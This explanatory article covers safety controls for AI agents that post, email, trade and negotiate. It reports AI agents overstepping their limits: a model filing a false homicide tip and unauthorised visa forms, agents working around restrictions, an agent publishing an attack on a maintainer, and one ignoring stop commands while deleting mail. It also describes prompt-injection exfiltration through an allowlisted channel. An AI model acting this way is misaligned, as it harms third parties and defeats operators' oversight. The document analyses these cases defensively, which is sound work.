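# Controls for AI agents whose work is acting on the outside world

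## Why a sandbox cannot hold an agent that works on the outside world

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task by planning, calling a software tool, reading the result and planning again. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use the word only for systems whose steps have observable side effects, such as a written file or a sent message, which excludes chatbots that only answer questions. Many agents write computer code. Others post on social media, handle email, trade, or bargain with suppliers and customers. Their output is a series of external effects, meaning changes outside the systems of the operator, the person or firm that runs the agent.

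Security engineers usually isolate a program they do not fully trust. That works well for a coding agent, but an agent whose job is to email strangers cannot do it from inside a sandbox. Its operator has to choose something between full isolation and free action. The operator can approve actions before release, delay them so that someone can still cancel them, cap their number or value, or run the agent for a while without carrying out anything it proposes. Each of these controls prevents some harm but also some useful work, and the trade-off is quite different for a tweet than for a stock order.

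### What a sandbox does

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment whose contents the operator can discard without affecting anything outside. For agents, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) defines sandboxing as running each tool or model under explicit limits: a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, and no passwords or keys unless the operator grants them. A coding agent in a sandbox works on a copy of the code. If it deletes the wrong folder or breaks every test, the developer can discard the copy and start again. Otherwise, the developer reads the work and copies it out if it is good. This suits code because the product is a file, and keeping a file in the sandbox until someone has inspected it does no harm.

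Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a sandbox for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The sandbox restricts the agent to certain directories and lets it connect only to approved servers. Both restrictions are necessary because a hijacked agent could send out the developer's login keys if the network were open, and could break out of the sandbox and regain network access if the file system were open. Within these limits the agent rarely has to stop and ask for permission, and in Anthropic's internal use the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. Sandboxing therefore speeds up coding work as well as making it safer, which helps explain why engineers choose it first.

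Sandboxing is a form of containment, which means keeping an agent's effects inside a boundary the operator controls. The idea is much older than agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how to keep a running program from passing information to outsiders. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom took up the same question for AI that might surpass human intelligence. They examined an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. An oracle can still affect the outside world through its answers, because people will act on them.

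Containment today has a more modest aim, which Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes as capping the "blast radius", the most damage an agent could do. The paper describes three setups. Code that Claude runs inside the chat product runs in a container that lasts only for the session. Claude Code uses the sandbox described above, on the developer's own machine. Claude Cowork, a product for office workers who cannot judge a shell command, runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has opened to it.

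### Where the boundary gives way

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* states the condition that all of these builds depend on. The sandbox has to mediate every relevant effect, because one unfiltered channel is enough to defeat it.

Cowork had such a channel. The product cannot function without reaching Anthropic's own servers, so their address was on the allowlist, the list of permitted destinations. An outside researcher demonstrated an attack through this channel using prompt injection, which is text placed in a page, message or file to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The program checking outgoing traffic allowed the upload because the address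 was approved. Anthropic's engineers wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." They now treat an allowlist entry as granting every function reachable through that address, and they fixed the vulnerability by rejecting any request that lacks the session's own access token.

An email agent has this hole by design, because its mail server must be on the allowlist and the agent can reach any email address through it. The token fix does not work here either. A harmful email leaves from the user's own account with valid credentials, just as a useful one does, so a network filter cannot tell them apart. They differ in recipient and wording, so the control has to examine the action itself.

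Deleting the sandbox afterwards does not reverse what the agent did outside it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, points out that messages and payments often cannot literally be undone because the agent does not own them. Restoring an earlier state can add to the damage. If an operator resets an agent to a snapshot taken before it made a payment, the agent has no record of the payment and may make it again.

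### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

How much a mistake costs depends largely on what anyone can do about it afterwards. Zhai and colleagues sort actions with the help of an idea from database theory, the saga, in which each step of a long transaction comes paired with a step that makes up for it. Leaving aside actions that change nothing, such as reading a page, they distinguish three classes. An action *a* is reversible if some inverse action puts the world back exactly as it was. In their notation, exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, where "id" stands for no change at all. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but a further step, a compensating action, leads to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the price of it is prohibitive. Each kind of outward work has examples of all three:

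| Work | Reversible | Compensable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting | Scheduling a post, then deleting it before it appears | Announcing the wrong opening hours, then posting a correction | Publishing a customer's home address, which readers have seen |
| Emailing | Writing a draft, then clearing it | Sending the wrong meeting time, then the right one | Sending a confidential file, which the recipient has opened |
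| Trading | Placing an order in the firm's own queue, then removing it | Buying the wrong shares, then selling them at the current price | Completing a payment that has settled |
| Negotiating | Preparing an offer, then changing it before sending | Accepting a bad deal, then cancelling for a fee | Telling the seller the most the buyer would pay |

Zhai and colleagues prove that a compensable action that conflicts with the user's wishes causes some unavoidable loss, and that nobody can fully satisfy those wishes after a conflicting irreversible action. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so it establishes little by itself, but it is a useful guide to design. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it cannot retrieve a delivered email. To limit the harm from mistakes that still happen, designers have to change the tools, by adding ways to cancel actions or by moving irreversible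 steps to the end of the task.

Another proposal is a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools whose actions are harmless to repeat or can be exactly undone. This ratio can mislead when an agent acts on the outside world. An email agent with tools for reading, searching, drafting and sending scores three out of four, but all the external harm comes through sending.

The classes are less firm than the table suggests. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, while *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Each view seems right about some emails. A second email can correct a wrong meeting time, because the harm comes from a false belief, but it cannot undo the leak of a contract, because what the recipient learned is true.

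The timing of an action matters as much as its content. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state is fully recorded, it can be written back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A draft email meets all three, as does an email waiting in a send-delay queue. Once the email leaves the queue, it is on someone else's server and the sender can no longer withdraw it, except perhaps from a colleague on the same mail system who has not opened it yet. After the recipient has read it, withdrawing it cannot undo what they learned. The recipient matters too, because sending a price list to a colleague is routine, but sending it to the other side of a negotiation may decide the price.

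A delayed undo can go wrong even when no outsider is involved. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a second writer edit it afterward, then tried to remove the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all eight trials. A merge that removed only the agent's change succeeded in the four trials where the edits were in separate paragraphs, and did not go ahead in the four where they touched the same line. The files were small and artificial, but the mechanism is general. If a firm reverses a mistaken trade after a colleague has hedged it, the firm still holds the hedge, which no longer offsets anything.

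A fixed label on each tool is therefore of limited use. When Sufi, with AI assistance, rated 148 tools against the project's own draft list, 75 ratings agreed and 67 were more severe, partly because of different assumptions about who might observe a change. An "undo" button can hide this problem from the user. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary software through its windows and buttons, includes a rollback screen that marks the effects it cannot undo. Of the 435 works coded for *Always-On Agents*, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism.

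### The Rule of Two

Some harmful actions are the agent's own errors, and others are the work of an outsider who has found a way to steer it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, deals with the outsider. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
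- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all of them at once, the agent should not run autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or some other reliable validation. Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Models have become much harder to hijack, but attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying, and anyone can write to a public email address repeatedly. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after a hundred adaptive attempts.

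Meta's example is a hypothetical Email-Bot that summarises new mail, consults the inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the bot can read untrusted mail, access private data and send messages to the attacker. Removing any one of these abilities stops the attack but also limits the bot. If it reads only trusted senders, it misses mail from new customers. If it has no access to private data, it cannot use the inbox it is supposed to manage. The remaining options are to let it write only to trusted recipients or to have a person check each draft, though checking takes up part of the time the bot was meant to save.

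The problem is harder for a negotiating agent. Its untrusted input is the other party's messages, and that party has a strong incentive to manipulate it. Its private data includes the budget and the worst terms its principal would accept. Its outward action is the offer. Meta allows an agent to switch configurations within a session, for instance to browse the web first and then permanently lose its outward channel before it opens internal systems. That suits research followed by analysis, but a negotiating agent has to read messages, make private calculations and reply in every round, so a permanent switch would end the talks.

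The rule also leaves much harm unaddressed, as Meta acknowledges. It does not cover an agent's own mistakes, and a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it oversteps while trying to help, it misjudges what an action will affect, someone has injected instructions, or the model pursues a goal of its own. The Rule of Two is designed mainly to address injection, so an agent that reads only trusted mail can still write to the wrong person. In practice, most agents that act on the outside world therefore depend mainly on the rule's supervision clause, and "supervision" covers very different arrangements.

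### Four controls

One option is to do without the agent. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries advise organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. Where an agent is worth having, four controls provide most of the protection.

Staged release holds a proposed action at an approval gate until a person, a rule or another model approves it. A fixed rule is fast and cheap to run but covers only the cases its author foresaw. A person can judge unforeseen cases, but only while paying attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the prompts they saw, which may reflect inattention. The gate can also review actions together, using an outbox that holds all of a task's external effects until a person or an automated check has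 reviewed the whole task.

Reversible-action buffers, such as draft folders and send delays, hold an action back or keep it undoable for a time. A send delay is less burdensome than an approval gate because the action goes ahead unless someone stops it, rather than waiting for someone to approve it. However, the delay is useless if nobody checks the action before it ends.

Rate limits cap how many actions an agent may take in a given time. They apply whatever the action is, so they work against errors that nobody predicted. But they let the first harmful action through, and one action can be ruinous. Operators who handle money therefore add an exposure cap, which limits the total value at risk, and usually a kill switch, a control outside the agent that stops all its further actions at once.

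In shadow mode, the agent runs on live inputs, and the operator records its proposed actions without carrying them out. The agent therefore cannot cause external harm, but it also gets no work done. The operator can use the records to estimate how often the agent would have gone wrong. This estimate is incomplete where the work depends on replies, because messages such as offers are never sent.

### Measuring protection and cost

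The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a control stops before they take effect. The false block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Anthropic measured both for auto mode, an approval gate in which a second model reviews Claude Code's riskier actions. A quick first pass caught 93.4% of a set of real overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second review of the actions it flagged lowered the false block rate to 0.4% but also lowered the catch rate to 83%. The 83% is a rough figure because the set had only 52 overreaching actions, and it comes from coding work. Only the trade-off between the two rates carries over to email and trading.

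Delay is the time a control adds between the agent's proposal and its effect. An hour's delay doesn't matter for a newsletter but is far too long for most trades. Harm left after reversal is the loss that remains once the operator has undone what it can and compensated for the rest, including the cost of that compensation.

A simple relation connects the protective side of these measures:

remaining harm = number of actions × share harmful × (1 − catch rate) × loss per harmful action

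The loss here is the average after any reversal. Staged release affects the catch rate. A buffer raises that rate if someone spots the error within the window, while a later undo lowers the loss instead. A rate limit reduces the number of actions, including useful ones. Shadow mode estimates the share of actions that are harmful before the operator risks anything. The work lost to false blocks is the number of actions × the share that are harmless × the false block rate × the value of a completed action. Since nearly everything a decent agent does is harmless, the false block rate applies to far more actions than the catch rate does, and a small rise in it can block a lot of useful work.

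A gate's catch rate is an imperfect measure of the protection it gives. A gate that stops nine harmful actions in ten protects poorly if the tenth is the expensive one, so where losses vary widely, the catch rate should count the money at stake as well as the number of actions. Errors also come in runs, because an agent that misreads an instruction may misapply it a thousand times. Attackers look for whatever the gate misses, so a catch rate measured on honest mistakes will probably overstate how well the gate stops attacks. The miss rates of two stacked controls multiply only if the controls miss different things, and a reviewer who knows that a filter has passed a message may well read it less carefully.

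## Posting in public: three cases

A website usually files or publishes a submission as soon as it arrives, so people have few chances to stop an agent that posts. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, AI-written text reached a police department, a volunteer programmer and the users of a debate forum, none of whom had agreed to receive it. The operators took different precautions. Anthropic gave its model a list of prohibitions, an anonymous hobbyist gave an agent a blog and mostly left it alone, and researchers at the University of Zurich read the AI's comments before posting them.

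### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted an invented witness account to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicides. Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the assignment as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", so the model chose its own task as well as carrying it out. It landed on a page about an unsolved killing, with a form for witnesses. It wrote that it could "recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street mentioned on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. It also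 asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields empty.

*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything "destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms. The model had to judge what counted as destructive, and a false tip destroys nothing in the ordinary sense because it only adds a record to a database. Anthropic believes Claude was producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but a detective would have received the same false statement either way.

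No detective received the tip. It entered police records, but a spam filter on the police side flagged the notification email, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the tip never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, the unit that vets tips. Officials have not explained why the filter flagged it. The blank contact fields may have contributed to this, in which case a model that filled in the form more carefully would have done more harm. An investigator could have wasted hours looking for a person who did not exist, or found a real person who happened to live on that street.

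Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7 (its own report gives October 8). Part of the delay came from the order of the search. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that Anthropic had begun reading through its test records in July. The company started with cybersecurity tests in which the internet should have been off, and only later reached tests that had live access by design. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". Late notice matters because the police can discard a false tip only if they know it is false.

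The report's other form case involved a government website that Anthropic did not name. The model was supposed to stop before submitting the forms but submitted them anyway, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) identifies the forms as 20 US visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and reports that the State Department had not processed any of them when they came to light. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the agents filed them after the practice versions of the form failed to load.

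Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in the report "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot finish a task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The report's remaining cases involve models that worked around technical restrictions to finish ordinary assignments. Anthropic rates all of this behaviour as less severe than the incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The visa forms fit the description of persistence well, but the homicide tip does not, because nothing on the police page blocked the model. Training a model to stop at obstacles would therefore help with the visa forms but probably do little to prevent the tip.

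### Which control would have stopped the forms

The obvious fix is to ban the agent from submitting forms, but the effect depends on whether the ban is in the instructions or built into the browser. An instruction would probably have prevented the tip, since the model seems to have followed the prohibitions it had. It might not always work, though, because the agent in the visa case submitted when it was meant to stop first. A browser that blocked every form submission would have stopped the tip and all 20 applications.

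The hard version of the ban would also block search boxes, filters and booking pages, though, because they are forms too. Without them, a test of whether a model can use ordinary websites loses much of its content. To preserve those tasks, an operator could block submissions only to government addresses. That would have blocked the State Department submission but not the homicide tip, because the Philadelphia site has a .com address.

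An approval gate would almost certainly have stopped the tip, since hardly anyone who read it would have allowed it to be sent. But reviewing every submission would be slow. According to Park, Anthropic runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times because a model handles the same task a little differently on each attempt. At 30 seconds per submission, a reviewer would need more than eight hours to check a thousand. A quicker check was possible in this test because the model generated its tasks before performing them. A person could have read the list and removed the one about a murder. Police said that Anthropic has since shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests.

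A delay of a day or a week would not have stopped the tip by itself, because nobody at Anthropic looked at the submission for 72 days. A cap on submissions would not have stopped it either, because one submission was enough, but a cap could have helped with the visas. If Anthropic had allowed only one submission per outside site, counted across all runs, until a person had looked at it, the application in May would have used up the allowance and the 19 in August would have stayed in the queue.

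Anthropic also had an automatic check in place by the end of August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious. It blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The webpage test had internet access on purpose, so the classifier would probably not have flagged a polite message in a public form. Anthropic has since built tooling that blocked every case in the October report when its engineers tried it on them. This test is weak because the engineers already knew the cases, and it doesn't show how many harmless submissions the tooling would block.

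Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably. This prevents virtually all harm of this kind, but it also wrongly blocks every task that needs the live web. Park notes that searching for hard-to-find information is very difficult to imitate offline, and that AI companies normally run public search benchmarks on the real internet, so a laboratory that runs them differently cannot compare its scores with anyone else's. Anthropic has moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others.

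Reducing live testing has another drawback, which is harder to measure. Evaluations are one of the places where bad behaviour is first noticed. Customers' agents will still be using the web, so a customer may be the first to discover the next problem of this kind. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. It adds that people give models vague tasks every day, which is a good reason not to rely on the wording of instructions alone.

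### An attack on a volunteer programmer

The agent "MJ Rathbun" ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use ordinary programs and accounts with little supervision. On February 10, 2026, according to the Longterm Wiki, it proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. The change replaced one function with another in three files and supposedly made an operation 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal, saying the project reserved this issue for human contributors.

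About 30 to 40 minutes later, the agent published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. The programmer Willison (2026) describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* how the agent then replied to the rejection with a link to the post. In the post, the agent complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of "gatekeeping", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*.

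The operator came forward anonymously about a week later, and Shambaugh published the statement with a commentary in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In it, the operator said, "I did not review the blog post prior to it posting". The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and guided it day to day with messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days.

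So the agent was already bringing some decisions to its operator, who had told it to stop. A formal approval gate would have put the same decisions in front of the same person. The operator might have paid more attention to a finished draft that insulted a named stranger than to a notice about a code comment, but the mildness of the later rebuke gives little reason to think so.

The agent also ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The sandbox did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent was designed to have access to a public blog. The operator had asked for frequent posts so they could follow the agent's work by reading them instead of receiving messages. The blog was in effect a public activity log, and a private one would have given the operator the same information. Holding each post for approval would also have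 done almost no harm, since posts about bug fixes are not urgent.

The agent's "soul" document, a file describing its personality, contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. The only firm prohibitions were against being an "asshole" and leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." Like "destructive" in Anthropic's list, "asshole" depends on the model's own judgement of what it is doing. A mechanical rule that held any post naming a real person would have caught the attack, but it would also have delayed some harmless posts thanking other programmers.

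All of this assumes that the operator's statement is true. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent acted autonomously, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human only pretended to be an agent. An operator who wants an attack published will approve it and can switch off any rule, so by these odds a gate controlled by the operator had at most a 75% chance of preventing the post. If this operator would have read and refused the draft half the time, the chance falls to 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38%. The one-half is only a guess for illustration, but the gate was clearly less useful than one might assume from how little effort it takes.

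A one-day delay would have been somewhat weaker still, because this operator rarely intervened. The agent might not have reconsidered the post on its own either. It did publish an apology during the same 59-hour stretch of activity, but apparently after public criticism and a rebuke from the operator, and an unpublished draft would have provoked neither.

Matplotlib's own approval step worked. A maintainer had to accept the code before it entered the library, and Shambaugh refused it. The agent then turned to a channel that required no approval. An operator who requires approval for one kind of output should therefore check where else the agent can publish, because a refusal may prompt it to write there instead.

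### What deleting a post leaves behind

The attack stayed online after the agent apologised for it. Deleting it would have been easy and would have spared Shambaugh some further readers. But although deletion removes nearly all of a post from the host's server, the harm is in what readers believe and in the copies they have made, and the operator can't control either.

Suppose that every reader of a post does the same amount of harm to its subject. Then:

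share of harm prevented by a takedown ≤ 1 − (readers before removal ÷ readers the post would have had in total)

If a post would eventually draw 10,000 readers and 8,000 of them come in the first two days, removing it after two days prevents at most a fifth of the harm. Attention to an online quarrel tends to come early, and an operator who rarely checks in will find out late. In the Philadelphia case, apparently no one read the tip before the police removed it, so there was nothing left to repair, but only because the spam filter had caught it. If an investigator had acted on the tip in July, deleting the record in October would not have recovered any of the time spent.

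The formula sets an upper limit because copies keep circulating after the original is deleted. Search engines and archives store pages, people take screenshots, and many sites immediately email new comments to subscribers. The attack on Shambaugh also spread because Willison linked to it, 404 Media quoted it, and Shambaugh had to describe the accusations to answer them. The news site Ars Technica published an article on the affair, then withdrew it because it contained quotes that an AI had fabricated. By then, deleting the post from the agent's blog would have left most of the story online, including the fabricated quotes, which the agent had not produced.

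Reaching readers is harder than finding copies. Someone who read the attack on its first day and never returned would not know that the author had withdrawn it, and a later visitor who finds an empty page would not learn that the accusation was unfounded. A correction also has a limited effect on the people who see it. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people keep using a false claim in their reasoning after accepting that it is false, a pattern known as the continued influence effect. A published accusation therefore usually needs both a takedown, which is a partial reversal, and a correction, which is a compensating action, and some harm remains after both.

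Taking a post down can also hurt the person it attacked, because it makes it harder for them to prove what the post said. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut down the agent but asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would survive. A notice at the top of the post, stating that its claims are false and linking to the reply, would preserve the evidence and reach anyone who follows an old link. But it would also leave the insult online, so the person attacked, rather than the operator, should probably choose between a takedown and a notice.

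### Reviewed comments on Reddit

Members of the Zurich research team read their AI-written comments before posting them, a precaution the other two operators had skipped. From November 2024 to March 2025 they posted the comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it, to measure whether a language model could change people's minds. The review was meant "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published", in words Willison quotes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The team posted more than a thousand comments in about four months, or roughly eight a day, which is a light load for a reviewer.

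404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes the comments that passed. In some, the AI posed as a survivor of sexual assault, and in others as a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit* reports that a separate bot scanned the profiles of the people the comments were meant to persuade, so that the replies could be tailored to them.

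The researchers decided not to publish their results, so the review has no known catch rate. It may have removed some abusive or dangerous text. Inattention cannot explain what happened here, because the team knew that the assault survivor did not exist. The deception was part of the experiment, so reviewers who applied their standard perfectly would still have released these comments. A catch rate counts only what the reviewer regards as harmful, and the readers' main complaint was about deception, which the team had accepted from the start.

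Reviewing comments one at a time is also a poor way to catch this kind of harm. A harmless-looking, sympathetic paragraph presented as a trauma counselor's is harmful because no counselor wrote it, because the reader may have disclosed something painful in reply, and because dozens of accounts were doing the same thing to the same community. A reviewer who checks only whether the text is offensive will miss these problems.

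The university had also given its approval. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by that approval, though it said the principal investigator had received a warning. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reported that the university later promised to investigate and to review its assessment process. The comments had therefore been approved twice, both times by people with an interest in the study going ahead.

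The forum's moderators told users about the experiment on April 26, 2025, after it had ended. The researchers had written to the moderators, admitting that they had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. In the email, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they defended the study by citing its "high societal importance". They also argued that getting prior consent was impractical. The argument has some force, because people who know they are debating a machine may respond differently, and covert persuasion by AI is a real danger worth measuring. But it explains only why the team could not warn each reader, not why nobody asked the moderators, who by their own account had helped more than a dozen research teams before.

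A delay before each comment would have changed nothing, because the only people who knew about the comments already approved of them. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that Reddit banned all the accounts, but the takedown came far too late. Readers had been arguing with invented people since November. The moderators' announcement, a compensating action, was more useful than the bans because it told users what they had been reading, but it could reach only those who still visited the forum or saw the news.

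Reddit's automated spam filters were the only control that acted during the experiment. They eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts (about 62%), according to *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Administrata's repost of 404 Media's reporting. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other users without telling its owner. Users had presumably read some of the comments before the bans. Reddit told 404 Media that it had not known about the experiment, so, as in Philadelphia, a general defence against junk stopped some messages for reasons that had little to do with what was wrong with them.

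If the experiment had needed the moderators' approval, they would very likely have refused under the forum's rules, and the live study would not have run. Some of what it offered could be learned without unwitting participants. The moderators pointed to an OpenAI experiment that used an offline archive of the same forum. But an archive cannot show how the person who held an opinion reacts, in a live conversation, to an argument written for them. The Zurich team wanted to measure exactly that, though in the end it gave up publishing the result.

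### People with no say in the approval

In all three cases, the person who could approve or stop the post was not the person it could hurt. Approval gates in general have this weakness, but it is more pronounced for posting than for other outward work. A firm that lets an agent make a bad trade loses its own money, so it has a reason to check. Anthropic risked embarrassment, while the Philadelphia police and a victim's family risked a misdirected investigation. Shambaugh's reputation was at stake, while the operator was anonymous. Operators who bear little of the loss will put little effort into review, because doing more would not serve their own interests.

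Before posting, an agent can check whether the people on the receiving end have already stated their terms, as they often have. This is a more modest requirement than asking every affected person first, which would end most posting, by humans as well as agents. The Reddit forum banned undisclosed AI comments. Matplotlib reserved the issue for human contributors, although it is unclear whether the agent could have read this before it wrote any code. The police form was for people with information about a killing, and a language model on a random page had none.

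An operator can use these terms to have the gate check, before release, whether the site accepts submissions from this kind of sender for this purpose. This check would have stopped the Zurich study before its first comment and the homicide tip before it was sent. It would not have stopped the attack on Shambaugh, because the agent published it on its own blog, where the only terms were its operator's. It would also keep agents from doing useful work on many sites, since a site that bans automated posts because of spam will also reject a careful correction.

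## Email: a deleted inbox and letters to strangers

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It deleted more than 200 without asking. Yue knew far more about unreliable AI than most users, and her own mail was at risk, whereas the people who could have stopped the agents in the posting cases had little to lose. In December 2025, agents in a public experiment called the AI Village sent thank-you notes to strangers until some recipients complained.

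Email gives an operator more chances to step in than a web form does, because each message passes through a mail system that can hold, count or reject it. Neither operator had set up its mail system to do any of this.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue was running OpenClaw, the software behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh. It had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). She then gave it her real inbox and again asked for suggestions, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reposted her account and a screenshot of what followed. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop, and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its keep list. Yue could not stop it from her phone. Windows Central's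 *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes there.

Her stop messages only added text to the conversation. Either OpenClaw did not pass them to the model in time, or the model continued despite them. She needed a kill switch she could use from her phone to stop the running program or cut off its access to the mailbox.

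The damage was probably modest. The agent's command moved mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days, so Yue could presumably recover most of it. If she had asked the agent to draft replies instead and it had ignored the same instruction to wait, it would have sent 200 emails that she could not have recalled.

### How an instruction drops out

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. A language model has no memory between steps, so at each step the software resends the whole conversation, including the user's requests and the contents of every email the model has opened. When this history approaches the limit of what the model can take in, called its context window, the software has a model write a summary and replaces the older history with it. Engineers call this compaction. A good summary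 covers the goal, such as "clean up the inbox", and the progress so far. It can easily leave out "wait until I tell you", because the task can continue without that instruction.

The agent's own statement is weak evidence against Yue's account. When she asked whether it remembered the rule, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", as quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). But her question mentioned the rule, and models readily agree with an upset user.

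A re-enactment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. An agent running on an open model, gpt-oss-120b, had tools to list, read and delete mail, and was told to suggest deletions but not carry them out. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the software compacted it into a summary. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without permitting any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted mail in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the rule remained (8%). Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

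The model that writes the summary seems to matter more than the model that acts on it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on rules such as "never send email outside the company". No model broke a rule that was still in its context, but after one compaction, which replaced earlier context with a summary, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek. Chen used very short summaries, and longer ones kept the rule more often, so a typical user would probably see lower rates.

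The effect of compaction also depended on where Chen put the rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction, but caused no extra violations when it was in the system message, the standing instructions that many agent programs preserve in full. Yue had apparently typed her rule into the chat as an ordinary user instruction.

Long jobs make the loss worse. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), of three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two were missing after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

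One remedy is to store the rules separately and reattach them after every compaction. In Chen's main test, this took only about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Wang and colleagues built a program that finds such rules automatically and retains more than 90% of them, compared with 17% for ordinary compaction. Any agent that works for hours should probably have something like this, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will obey the rules.

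### Overstepping in one run out of five

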